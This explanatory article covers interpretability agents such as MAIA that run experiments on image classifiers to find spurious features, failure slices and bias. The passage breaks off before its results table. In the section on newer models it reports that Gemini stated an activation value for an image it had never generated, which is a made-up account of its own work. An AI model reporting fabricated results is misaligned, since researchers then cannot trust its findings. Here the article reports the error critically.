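# Interpretability agents for finding spurious features and biases in vision classifiers

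## Spurious features, failure slices and demographic bias in image classifiers

An interpretability agent is a language model that writes and runs experiments on another model, reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Since 2024, researchers have tried such agents on image classifiers, which assign a photograph one label from a fixed list. They aim to find out whether a classifier relies on something other than the object in the picture, stop it from doing so, and identify the kinds of photographs or groups of people on which it makes mistakes.

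The faults are much older than the agents, and they go by a confusing number of names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities pursue the same goal under different headings and mostly cite their own members. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic and in fact took its cues from the faces of the people asking.)

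### From pixels to a label

A modern classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers that each contain many units. A unit is one neuron or channel. For every image that passes through the network it produces a number, its activation, which is high when the image contains the pattern to which the unit responds: an edge, say, or a patch of fur, or a stretch of water. The final layer turns the activations of the layer before it into one score per class by a weighted sum:

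score of class c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the classifier learns separate weights w and a separate offset b for each class. It labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Each term in the sum is one unit's contribution to one class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) uses the average contribution to find the units that matter most for a class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) treats a class's whole row of weights as a prototype of that class. The formula allows a unit to have a large weight for "cow" even if it doesn't respond to cows.

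Standard training adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training images, where the loss measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives only images and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. If most cow photographs show grass, a unit that responds to grass helps lower the average loss, and training can give it a large positive weight for "cow".

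Steinmann and colleagues collect several explanations for why a network learns the grass instead of the cow when both are in the picture. Networks tend to learn the easier of two predictive patterns, and grass is plausibly easier than an animal that comes in many poses. Sometimes the object is also the noisier signal, so the background is the better predictor on the available data. A large network can then memorise the few training images that break the pattern, which leaves it little reason to learn a better one.

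In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give a well-known example: a commercial recognition service labelled a cow correctly on an alpine pasture but missed cows on a beach. They then tested classifiers on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier trained on photographs from ten locations had an error rate of 19% on new photographs from those locations and 41% on photographs from nine others, which had a similar mix of animals. Cropping the photographs to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. Because a gap remained, the scenery cannot be the whole explanation; lighting and cameras also differ between locations.

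Newer networks still rely on backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues cut objects out of photographs in ImageNet, the standard dataset of 1,000 image classes, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other classes. Across 35 models, including CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the most distant backgrounds than on the most closely related ones. The pasted images look artificial, but that would lower accuracy on both kinds of background, and the gap remained after controlling for the object's size and placement. With the object removed altogether, six representative models still named the right class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Most of the evidence the models use does come from the object, though, since their accuracy was only 12 to 16 points lower for objects on a plain background than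 for the original photographs.

### Spurious features and reliance on them

A spurious feature is an image property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Whether a property is part of that meaning is a judgement about the task, and no statistic computed from the images can determine it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to flowers, which is sensible to use for the class "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Steinmann and colleagues make the same point with photographs of birds. If the task were to sort the photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be a distraction.

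Some spurious features reflect real correlations, such as the one between cows and grass. Others come from how the data was collected. Delzer and Bender cite a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another that detected pneumonia from markers specific to the hospital that took the X-ray. Collecting a wider range of photographs may weaken the link between horses and the copyright tag, but Wang and colleagues argue that it will leave a correlation like the one between otters and water as strong as before.

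A spurious feature is a property of the data that a given model may or may not use. A model relies on an attribute, such as a background, when its score changes systematically depending on whether the attribute is present. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) also include an object's colour, other objects nearby and the demographic traits of the people shown as such attributes. The clean way to measure reliance is to hold the object fixed and change the attribute. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measures reliance on backgrounds by pasting objects onto new ones and subtracting the model's accuracy with random backgrounds from its accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class.

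### Average and worst-group accuracy

Take an invented test set of 1,000 cow photographs:

| Background | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Beach | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The classifier's average accuracy is 95.1%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is 40%. Beach photographs make up a twentieth of the test set and account for 30 of the 49 errors. The average depends on the mix of photographs as much as on the classifier, which would score 69% on a set with equal numbers of each background. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data makes a model look better than it is because it repeats the mix in which the cue works.

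In general a group is one combination of attribute and label, so a full cow classifier would also need a group for other animals on grass, which it may mistake for cows. With D_g for the test images in group g, worst-group accuracy is the minimum over g of

(number of correct labels in D_g) / (number of images in D_g)

and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) still sets its training goal in these terms. The measure has two practical drawbacks. Somebody has to know which attribute to worry about and label the images for it. And the worst group is often small, so the estimate is rough: with 20 correct out of 50, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%.

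The table also doesn't show that the classifier relies on grass. The beach photographs may be overexposed, or the cows in them may be far away. To establish reliance, one would have to replace the grass with sand behind the same cow and see the "cow" score fall. A classifier can also rely on grass without losing accuracy. Suppose the "cow" score is 9 on grass and 6 on sand, while the runner-up class stays at 3. The classifier relies on grass but still labels all these cows correctly. The reliance won't affect accuracy until something else, such as fog, removes the remaining margin.

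### Failure slices and demographic bias

A failure slice is a describable subset of images, such as "cows on a beach", on which the classifier errs more often than it does overall. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) notes that a random handful of misclassified images does not qualify, despite its high error rate, because the images have nothing describable in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires accuracy inside the slice to be lower than accuracy outside it by more than a set margin, which was 10 points in its experiments with trained models. It sorts slices by three causes: spurious correlations, rare kinds of images and labelling errors. For example, a model may do badly on night photographs because the training set held few of them, or on a subclass because people often mislabelled it. A slice can therefore be real and well described without involving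 a spurious cue, and fixing it may take more data or better labels instead of the removal of a cue.

Demographic bias is a systematic difference in a classifier's scores or error rates between groups of people, such as men and women, or people with lighter and darker skin. It can overlap with spurious features and failure slices. Gender can be a spurious feature, just as a background can, and "women over sixty" can be a failure slice because the training set contains few of them. Demographic bias differs from other spurious correlations and failures mostly in why people object to it. Steinmann and colleagues observe that some correlations in the data reflect real patterns in society that people nonetheless do not want a model to reproduce, and that these differ little from ordinary spurious correlations technically. Methods for one therefore often work for the other.

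### Two standard test cases

Papers in this literature repeatedly use two datasets, both in the versions from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

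CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task is to classify hair as blond or dark. Gender correlates with the label, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues' network reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in their worst group, so they had fitted the exceptions to the spurious correlation but learned little from them that generalized to new images. Exact results vary with the training setup. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 90.7% and 64.9% for standard training on Waterbirds, and 46.4% on the worst group in a version of the dataset with a 100% correlation. Waterbirds also contains some wrong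 labels, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds results on a corrected version. Small differences between methods on the original dataset may therefore be unreliable.

Classifiers can also rely on cues beyond the known ones. Wang and colleagues examined units behind the hair-colour classes in CelebA and found some that responded to faces instead of hair. Apparently, the photographs that activated these units most showed people of one race, and those that activated them least showed people of another. They infer that a model may link brown skin with brown hair and fail on blond people with brown skin. This is plausible but based on a few pictures, and confirming it would require counting errors on that group. Still, it suggests a bias involving race, whereas researchers had been using the benchmark to study gender.

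### Three jobs

The first task is to find the units whose activation follows the spurious cue rather than the object. If the cue for "cow" is a grassy field, such a unit's activation stays high when the cow is removed from the image and drops when the field is removed. The units must also contribute enough to the class score to matter, since a grass detector that the final layer ignores does no harm. Whether a unit is spurious must be judged separately for each class, as the flower unit shows.

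The second is to remove their influence. The test is worst-group accuracy, or accuracy on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Average accuracy may well fall, and a small drop does not mean the repair has failed. If a repaired cow classifier scored 94% on grass and 80% on beaches, its average on the 1,000 photographs would drop from 95.1% to 93.3%, while its worst-group accuracy would double. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% worst-group and 93.5% mean accuracy on Waterbirds for group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group. However, group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and these labels are rarely available outside benchmarks.

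The third job is to name the failing cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues require that the model underperform on a slice and that the slice match a concept a person would recognise. If the slice is described in words, someone who has only the description should also be able to gather new photographs that fit it, and the classifier should do worse on those than on others. The description "cows near water" might fit all fifty beach photographs and still fail this check if the classifier has no trouble with cows beside a pond.

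The main reason to automate this work is that nobody can write down in advance what to look for. Methods that test a model against a fixed list of concepts will miss a copyright tag unless the list includes copyright tags, and Li and colleagues mainly criticise earlier tools for depending on predefined concepts and manual inspection. Manual inspection doesn't need a list, but it is slow. To cover ImageNet at just five units per class for one network, Wang and colleagues needed human judgements on 5,000 pairs of class and unit, of which 630 turned out to be spurious. Eyuboglu and colleagues add that people who inspect images by hand tend to see what they expected to see. Inspection also produces only a guess, which someone then has to test with new or altered images, revise and test again. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) say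 this cycle of exploration, hypothesis and controlled experiment is why understanding even widely used models takes so much effort, and they built their agent, MAIA, to take over much of it.

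## How an interpretability agent runs experiments on a vision model

MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), and a small library of Python functions. GPT-4V can access the subject model, the vision model under study, only by writing short programs that call these functions. A Python interpreter runs the programs and returns the resulting numbers and images to GPT-4V as its next input.

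GPT-4V first receives documentation for each function in the library, with examples, and instructions for its task, such as describing what unit 122 in layer 4 responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues adapt the agent to new tasks mainly by rewriting the task instructions.

### The library

The library has two classes. The System class wraps the part of the subject model under investigation. MAIA specifies a model, layer and unit, and can then pass any list of images to a function that returns the unit's activation for each one. The function also returns a copy of each image with everything darkened except the regions where the activation was highest. To study a whole classifier, Rott Shaham and colleagues replace the unit's activation with a class score and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

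The Tools class supplies images and helps with reading the results:

| Function | What it does | Model or data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | Returns the 15 real images with the highest activations | ImageNet validation set |
| `text2image` | Generates images from text prompts | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| `edit_images` | Changes one thing in an image according to an instruction | Instruct-Pix2Pix |
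| `describe_images` | Describes the highlighted region of each image | A separate GPT-4V instance |
| `summarize_images` | Describes what the highlighted regions of several images share | A separate GPT-4V instance |
| `log_experiment` | Saves results for later steps | None |

Dataset exemplars show what a unit responds to in real photographs, but they can't show which of two things that occur together causes the response. If the 15 strongest images for a unit all show cows on grass, the unit may be responding to either the cows or the grass. MAIA can test this by generating and editing images to change one and keep the other. As documented, though, the editing function only edits images that it first generates from a text prompt, so MAIA makes its controlled comparisons on synthetic images, not on the photographs that a classifier got wrong.

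The two description functions call a new instance of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments or hypotheses. Rott Shaham and colleagues added them to limit confirmation bias, since a model that expects to see grass may well report it. MAIA loses any result it doesn't save to the log. If new activations stay below a threshold set by the exemplar function, the log also adds an instruction to keep experimenting.

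### One run, from query to label

Suppose a user asks the agent what one unit in a cow classifier responds to. The steps below follow the procedure in MAIA's prompt, but the unit and its activations are invented.

MAIA first requests the dataset exemplars, as it often did in Rott Shaham and colleagues' experiments. They show cows and sheep in meadows, with activations between 8 and 10. The prompt asks for several hypotheses, some general and some specific, so MAIA writes down four: cows, grazing animals of any kind, grass, and animals only when they stand on grass. Then it writes a program to tell them apart:

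```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a cow standing in a meadow"] * 2
    edits = ["replace the cow with a wooden fence",
             "replace the grass with sand"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, maps = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(maps, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, maps, titles, notes)
```

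The program generates two cow pictures, replaces the cow in one and the grass in the other, and measures all four images:

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| First cow in a meadow | 8.9 |
| Same picture with a fence instead of the cow | 8.5 |
| Second cow in a meadow | 9.1 |
| Same picture with sand instead of grass | 1.2 |

The activation stays high without the cow and drops sharply without the grass, so only the grass hypothesis fits. However, the unit might be responding to anything green, or to any open field. MAIA writes a second program that generates images of an empty lawn, a football pitch, a green carpet and a field of ripe wheat. The activation is about 9 for the lawn and pitch, and below 3 for the carpet and wheat. MAIA then returns a description and the short label "short green grass". If the unit had also responded strongly to something unrelated, such as zebra stripes, MAIA's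 prompt would have required it to include both concepts in the description, joined by "OR".

MAIA ran tests of the same kind in real runs. For one unit, it generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, and for another, it put antelope horns on a horse. MAIA's prompt includes instructions to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, and to answer only after several experiments support the conclusion.

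### MILAN and the text-only agent

Two earlier systems by members of the same team each did part of this. MILAN (2022) is a captioning model that takes a unit's exemplars and describes the unit in one pass. It was trained on 60,000 descriptions that people wrote of units in seven vision models. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) criticise it for often missing broad concepts and giving overly narrow descriptions. MILAN runs no experiments to test its descriptions, so it cannot determine whether the cow or the grass produced the activation.

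The Automated Interpretability Agent (2023) was a language model that ran experiments by choosing inputs, observing a system's outputs and choosing further inputs. It worked only with text, so it could not make or inspect pictures. Its developers at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, introduced it together with FIND, a collection of functions that resemble computations inside trained networks. Because the developers wrote the functions, they could compare the agent's explanations with the right answers. MAIA adds vision to this experimental loop, and one of its tests also uses a system with a known answer.

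### Tests on units of trained models

Every later use of MAIA, such as choosing the units of a dog-breed classifier that don't depend on the background, depends on its ability to tell what a unit responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested this ability on 100 randomly chosen units in each of three networks: ResNet-152, an ordinary image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and the image half of CLIP. They drew more units from the later layers, where units tend to respond to more recognisable things.

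The MAIA paper compares MAIA's descriptions with those from MILAN, which was run on the same units, and from eight interpretability researchers, who described a quarter of them. The researchers received the same prompt as MAIA and wrote programs with the same library. They needed a median of 7 interactions per unit and up to 39 for the hard ones.

Nobody knows the correct description of a unit in a trained network, so the test measures how well a description predicts activations on new images:

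1. GPT-4 reads each candidate description and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit strongly and seven for unrelated images.
2. The prompts from all the descriptions of a unit go into one pool of 42.
3. Another instance of GPT-4 takes one description at a time and picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. The image generator DALL-E 3 turns these prompts into images, and the researchers measure the unit's average activation on each set.

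A good description produces high activations on the first set and low ones on the second. The common pool can also penalise incomplete descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to both trains and dogs, but one description mentions only trains. The seven "unrelated" images for that description may then include dogs, drawn from another description's prompts, which raise the average activation for that set. If no method's description mentions dogs, the pool contains no dog prompts and the omission isn't penalised.

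The averages below give the activation on fitting images first and on unrelated images second. CLIP-Dissect is a fixed pipeline that uses CLIP to match the images that most strongly activate a unit with captions from a large vocabulary.

| Source of the description | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
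| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| Human experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 1.97 / −0.23 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

(Rott Shaham and colleagues print 0.54 as MAIA's second figure for DINO, but their own layer-by-layer results average to −0.22.)

MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks. It roughly matches the human experts on DINO and CLIP and trails them on ResNet-152, although the human averages cover only a quarter of the units. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, MAIA does about as well as CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments. The average gap in activation between fitting and unrelated images is larger for CLIP-Dissect, at 2.23 against 2.17 for MAIA on ResNet-152 and 1.81 against 1.66 on CLIP. Units with a wide range of activations can dominate these averages, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also divided each unit's values by its own 95th percentile. On that measure, MAIA leads by 0.85 to 0.80 on ResNet-152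 and by 1.14 to 1.12 on CLIP.

DINO is the exception, and most of MAIA's lead there comes from a single layer, layer 9, where its descriptions average 6.31, compared with 3.50 for MILAN and 0.81 for CLIP-Dissect. All the methods struggle in the second and third groups of layers in ResNet-152. Images that fit MAIA's descriptions activate the units there only about 0.1 more than unrelated images do, and for the human experts' descriptions this gap is negative in both groups. The last group is much easier, and MAIA's gap there is more than 5. This is encouraging for work on spurious features, since researchers usually look for them in the final layers.

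A second test used real photographs and human judges. Participants read a description of a unit and saw four sets of four ImageNet images. One set activated the unit strongly, and the other three were random. Participants had to pick the activating set, with a 25% chance of guessing right. The test covered 25 units per network, with ten participants per task.

| Model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
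|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA again scores between MILAN and the experts, but this time the experts beat it on every network, by as much as 14 points on DINO. This result deserves more weight than the first because it doesn't depend on an image generator or on GPT-4's choice of prompts.

Still, an inaccurate description can pass this test. If a unit responds to grass and its strongest images show cows in meadows, a participant will pick the right set whether the description reads "cows" or "grass", because random ImageNet images rarely contain either. Finding spurious features depends on telling the two apart. The test also covers only a unit's highest activations, whereas *Beyond Top Activations (2025)*, a crowdsourced comparison of description methods, draws its images from the whole ImageNet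 validation set.

### Synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units, called synthetic neurons, to check descriptions against a known answer. Each combines an object detector, Grounded DINO, with a segmentation model, SAM, which outlines what the detector finds. If the researchers choose the concept "stripes", for example, the synthetic neuron takes an image, returns the detector's confidence that stripes are present as its activation, and highlights the stripes. MAIA runs experiments on synthetic neurons with the same functions it uses on real units.

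There are three types of neuron. The simplest respond to one concept. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and their activation is the mean of the two confidences when both are present. Conditional neurons respond to one concept only if another is also in the picture. One of them detects dogs only in images with a leash. Another detects horses only in images with grass, which is close to the kind of background dependence that matters for spurious features. The concepts come from the human annotations behind MILAN, so they reflect what people have seen in real units.

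Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the descriptions in a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. Each worker saw the true concept, such as "tail", and two descriptions from different sources, and had to pick the one closer to the concept. Ten workers made each comparison.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 0.73 |
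| MAIA or human experts | 0.53 |
| Human experts or MILAN | 0.83 |

Both comparisons with the experts cover only the quarter of the neurons that the experts described, about 21. Rott Shaham and colleagues read the 0.53 as a slight preference for MAIA and report confidence intervals of ±0.001 or less. But 21 neurons and ten judges give only about 210 judgements, and an ordinary binomial calculation then gives a margin of about ±0.07, so the result is a tie. MAIA's advantage over MILAN is larger than the margin of error, which is about ±0.03 with about 850 judgements.

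A judge in a forced choice also has to pick the better description even when both are wrong, so the 0.73 isn't the share of neurons that MAIA described correctly. Synthetic neurons are cleaner than real ones. They can only represent concepts that the detector recognises, which excludes edges and Rott Shaham and colleagues' example of the wheel-and-spoke pattern common to flowers and bicycle tyres. A unit that responds to a pattern without a common name is probably harder to describe, so MAIA's success on synthetic neurons is a best case.

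### What each tool contributes

Rott Shaham and colleagues then removed or replaced tools and repeated the prediction test on the quarter of the units that the experts had described. They report that MAIA did worse with only dataset exemplars, and also with only generated images, than with both. Their appendix gives average activations on fitting images under three headings:

| Model | ImageNet | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
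|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

The appendix doesn't give separate results for the full system and a version that uses only generated images, so these numbers don't measure how much the real images add. Generated images raise the average by more than half on CLIP but barely raise it on ResNet-152.

Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raises the average by 30% on ResNet-152 and 20% on CLIP but lowers it by 5% on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the quality of its tools limits the agent more than its ability to use them. But part of the gain may arise because DALL-E 3 also produced the test images. An agent that experiments with DALL-E 3 may find descriptions that work especially well on pictures in its style. Zaigrajew and colleagues observed this effect with their own method, which scored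 lower when it used a different generator from the one that produced the benchmark images. The two versions did equally well on an evaluation without generated images. Running MAIA's test with a third generator, or with photographs, would show how much of the improvement is real.

### Images that ignore the instruction, and stopping too soon

Some of MAIA's errors come from its image tools. Instruct-Pix2Pix sometimes fails to remove an object, removes the wrong one, or changes much more of the picture than instructed. It has particular trouble with unusual edits, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion is unreliable with negative prompts (if the prompt is for a flagpole without a flag, the image may still include a flag) and attaches properties to the wrong objects.

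Such errors can reverse a conclusion. If the editor leaves the grass in place when MAIA tries to replace it with sand, the unit's activation stays high and it appears not to depend on grass. The library's documentation therefore includes an instruction to phrase edits as replacements, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt rather than removing the tie. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that failures still occur. The blind descriptions may reveal some of them, but they cover only the highlighted regions and can miss changes elsewhere in the image.

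MAIA's reasoning can show confirmation bias. When it generates an image with a higher activation than any of the exemplars, it sometimes bases its answer on that image alone and stops testing. In the published example, one underwater scene scored high and MAIA returned a description specific to that scene without any further test. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it tells MAIA to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments. That rule gives the most extreme image more influence than a consistent pattern across many images.

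The blind descriptions and the requirement for several hypotheses are meant to counter this, but neither fully does. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples. The invented run above does the same, rejecting three hypotheses after testing only two pairs of pictures. A careful experimenter would have generated twenty pairs, with different cows and meadows, and checked that each edit had worked.

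For these reasons they write that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight", and that a person has to catch its mistakes. They add that failing to find a problem doesn't prove there is none. This caution is especially important in bias audits, where a clean result might tempt someone to skip further checks. To address premature conclusions, Li and colleagues gave their 2025 agent, SAIA, a step in which it tests its own explanation.

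### Newer models behind the agent

The choice of language model mattered a lot in 2024. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two free alternatives to GPT-4V, the open model LLaVA-Next and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both could follow the task and write experiments, but they tended to caption the resulting images instead of revising a hypothesis. They also copied examples from the documentation and kept generating a dog standing on grass. In one case, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that had never been generated. LLaVA-Next accepted only one image at a time, and its code often didn't run.

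MAIA's published results come from an agent built on GPT-4V, which has long been superseded. Li and colleagues built SAIA from MAIA's library but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also let the agent write several blocks of code and reuse variables from earlier ones, whereas MAIA had to put each experiment into a single function. Better language models should make fewer of the reasoning errors above, but they won't help when an image editor leaves the grass in place unless they also check the edited picture.

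Lopez Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA built on open-source models, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticize both as complex systems that are themselves hard to interpret. *AnyBottle (2026)* also uses MAIA with vision-language models that run locally. Its shortened prompt fits models with a context of 32,000 tokens, and after 25 rounds the software prompts the agent to conclude. The editing function accepts existing images, so the agent can make controlled changes to real photographs. However, the prompt recommends only one to three images or edits per program, so an agent that follows it will have to repeat its experiments to avoid the small samples that were a problem in the original MAIA.

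## Using an agent to find and drop spurious units

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested whether MAIA's experiments can make a classifier more robust. They took a network that classifies dogs by breed and relies partly on the background, ran MAIA on 50 of its units, and built a new final layer from the 22 units that MAIA judged to respond to a breed rather than its surroundings. Accuracy on dogs with switched backgrounds rose from 73.1% to 83.7%. However, a final layer that uses all 50 units already reaches 77.9% without MAIA, and the paper has no comparison showing how much of the remaining gain comes from MAIA's choices.

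### Dogs on switched backgrounds

The images come from *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 152,064 artificial images of four dog breeds in six locations. Lynch and colleagues filled in a prompt template with a breed, a location, a pose, a fur colour and a time of day, and generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A second model captioned each image, and they discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". Because the prompt specifies the location, they could control exactly how often each breed appears in each one.

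The benchmark has six versions. Rott Shaham and colleagues used the easy "one-to-one" version, in which each breed has a background of its own:

| Breed | Main background in training | Other background in training | Background at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Beach | Dirt |
| Labrador | Dirt | Beach | Desert |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Beach | Snow |
| Corgi | Snow | Beach | Jungle |

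The training data comes in two batches. Each breed's main background appears in 97% of its images in one batch and 87% in the other. Rott Shaham and colleagues had 25,344 images for training and validation, which matches the two batches combined, with 3,168 images per breed in each, so the main backgrounds presumably cover 92% of their data. The other 8% are beach pictures, in which all four breeds are equally common, so a beach background doesn't help predict the breed.

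In the test images, bulldogs and labradors swap backgrounds, and so do dachshunds and corgis. This is a harder test than one with balanced backgrounds, because the background still predicts a breed, but the wrong one. A classifier that used only the background would get every test image wrong, while random guessing would get 25% right. Lynch and colleagues' ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, got 72.15% right with standard training. All the methods they tried scored 98 to 99% on new images with the training backgrounds, so the swap lowers the standard network's accuracy by about 26 points, but the network clearly uses the dog as well.

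The mistakes also suggest that the classifier relied on the background. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common error was labeling dachshunds in snow as labradors, the breed that appeared in snow during training.

Rott Shaham and colleagues preferred Spawrious to Waterbirds and CelebA because those datasets have only two classes and are simpler to classify.

### Narrowing 512 units to 50

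Rott Shaham and colleagues trained the subject model, a ResNet-18, with a single pass through 22,810 images. The validation set of another 2,534 images had the same link between breed and background. The layer before the class scores has 512 units.

They did not run MAIA on all 512. They first selected 50 with ℓ1 regularisation, which fits a new final layer while charging a price for every weight that isn't zero. Write aⱼ(x) for the activation of unit j on image x. As before, the score of breed c is a weighted sum,

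s_c(x) = Σⱼ w_cj aⱼ(x) + b_c

and logistic regression turns the four scores into probabilities:

p(c | x) = exp(s_c(x)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(x))

In standard notation, the ℓ1 fit chooses the weights w and offsets b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σ_c Σⱼ |w_cj|

over the n validation images, where yᵢ is the correct breed for image xᵢ. The first term is the average loss, and the second is λ times the total size of the weights. With this penalty, a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the average loss at a rate greater than λ. A unit drops out when all four of its weights are zero. A larger λ removes more units, and Rott Shaham and colleagues tuned it until 50 remained.

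Before fitting, they rescaled each unit's activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Otherwise the penalty would favour units with large activations, since these need only small weights.

The ℓ1 fit finds units that predict the label on the biased data, whatever the reason. Only corgis appear in snow in that data, so a unit that responds to snow may well be among the 50.

### SELECTIVE or SPURIOUS

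MAIA examined each of the 50 units in a separate run and had to return one of two verdicts. The prompt defines them roughly as follows:

- SELECTIVE: the unit activates for one breed and for no other, even weakly, and does so across a variety of contexts.
- SPURIOUS: the unit activates for more than one breed, activates for a breed only in particular contexts, or depends on something other than the dog.

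A unit counts as active if the returned image has a highlighted region with a red outline. If MAIA is unsure, the prompt tells it to lean towards SPURIOUS.

For this task, the dataset exemplars came from the biased validation images, which rarely show a breed outside its usual background. MAIA therefore needed generated images, such as a labrador in snow or a corgi in the desert. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA often tested all four breeds in different environments. When all the exemplars had the same background, it also tested whether the unit depended on that background.

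The prompt defines "spurious" more broadly than usual, counting any unit that isn't specific to one breed, even if it ignores the background. Corgis and dachshunds both have short legs, so a unit that responds to short legs would be SPURIOUS under these rules, yet short legs are a legitimate way to tell these breeds from bulldogs and labradors. MAIA rejected 28 units, and the paper doesn't break them down by reason, so some may have been harmless.

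The prompt tells MAIA to update its hypothesis only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. This rule is repeated from the unit-description task and fits this task badly, because the best evidence that a "corgi" unit depends on snow is a *low* activation for a corgi in the desert. The rule also conflicts with the stopping criteria, which tell MAIA to reject units that depend on context. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report how often this conflict caused a wrong verdict.

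### What removing a unit means here

A small example with invented weights shows why leaving out units can help. Suppose each unit's activation is 1 when its pattern is present and 0 when it isn't. The "corgi" score gets 2 points for a corgi's shape and 3 for snow, and the "dachshund" score gets 2 points for a dachshund's shape and 3 for jungle.

| Image | "Corgi" score | "Dachshund" score | Label |
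|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi in snow | 5 | 0 | Corgi |
| Corgi in jungle | 2 | 3 | Dachshund |
| Corgi in jungle, without the snow and jungle units | 2 | 0 | Corgi |

Rott Shaham and colleagues went a step further than deleting terms from the old sum. They discarded the old final layer and fitted a new one that can use only the units MAIA kept. If S is the set of those 22 units, the new layer minimises

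(1/n) Σᵢ −log p_S(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p_S comes from the scores s_c(x) = Σ_{j in S} w_cj aⱼ(x) + b_c. There is no penalty on the weights this time. The layer has 88 weights and four offsets, and they fitted it on the same 2,534 biased validation images.

Removing units here means leaving them out of the inputs to a new last layer. The rest of the network doesn't change, so it still computes all 512 activations. The snow unit still responds to snow, but no class score depends on it.

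This makes the repair easy but heavily dependent on the screening. The new layer learns from data in which the background predicts the breed, so if any of the 22 units carries information about the background, the fit will tend to use it. For example, a corgi unit might respond in every environment but most strongly in snow. It could pass the prompt's test, and the new layer would then set its weights to suit corgis in snow and might miss some in the jungle. This is one plausible source of the remaining errors. MAIA also labels each SELECTIVE unit with the breed it responds to, but the refit doesn't use these labels, so a "corgi" unit may contribute to the score of any breed.

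### The results

The table lists every result in the paper's comparison. The column on the penalty is important for interpreting them.

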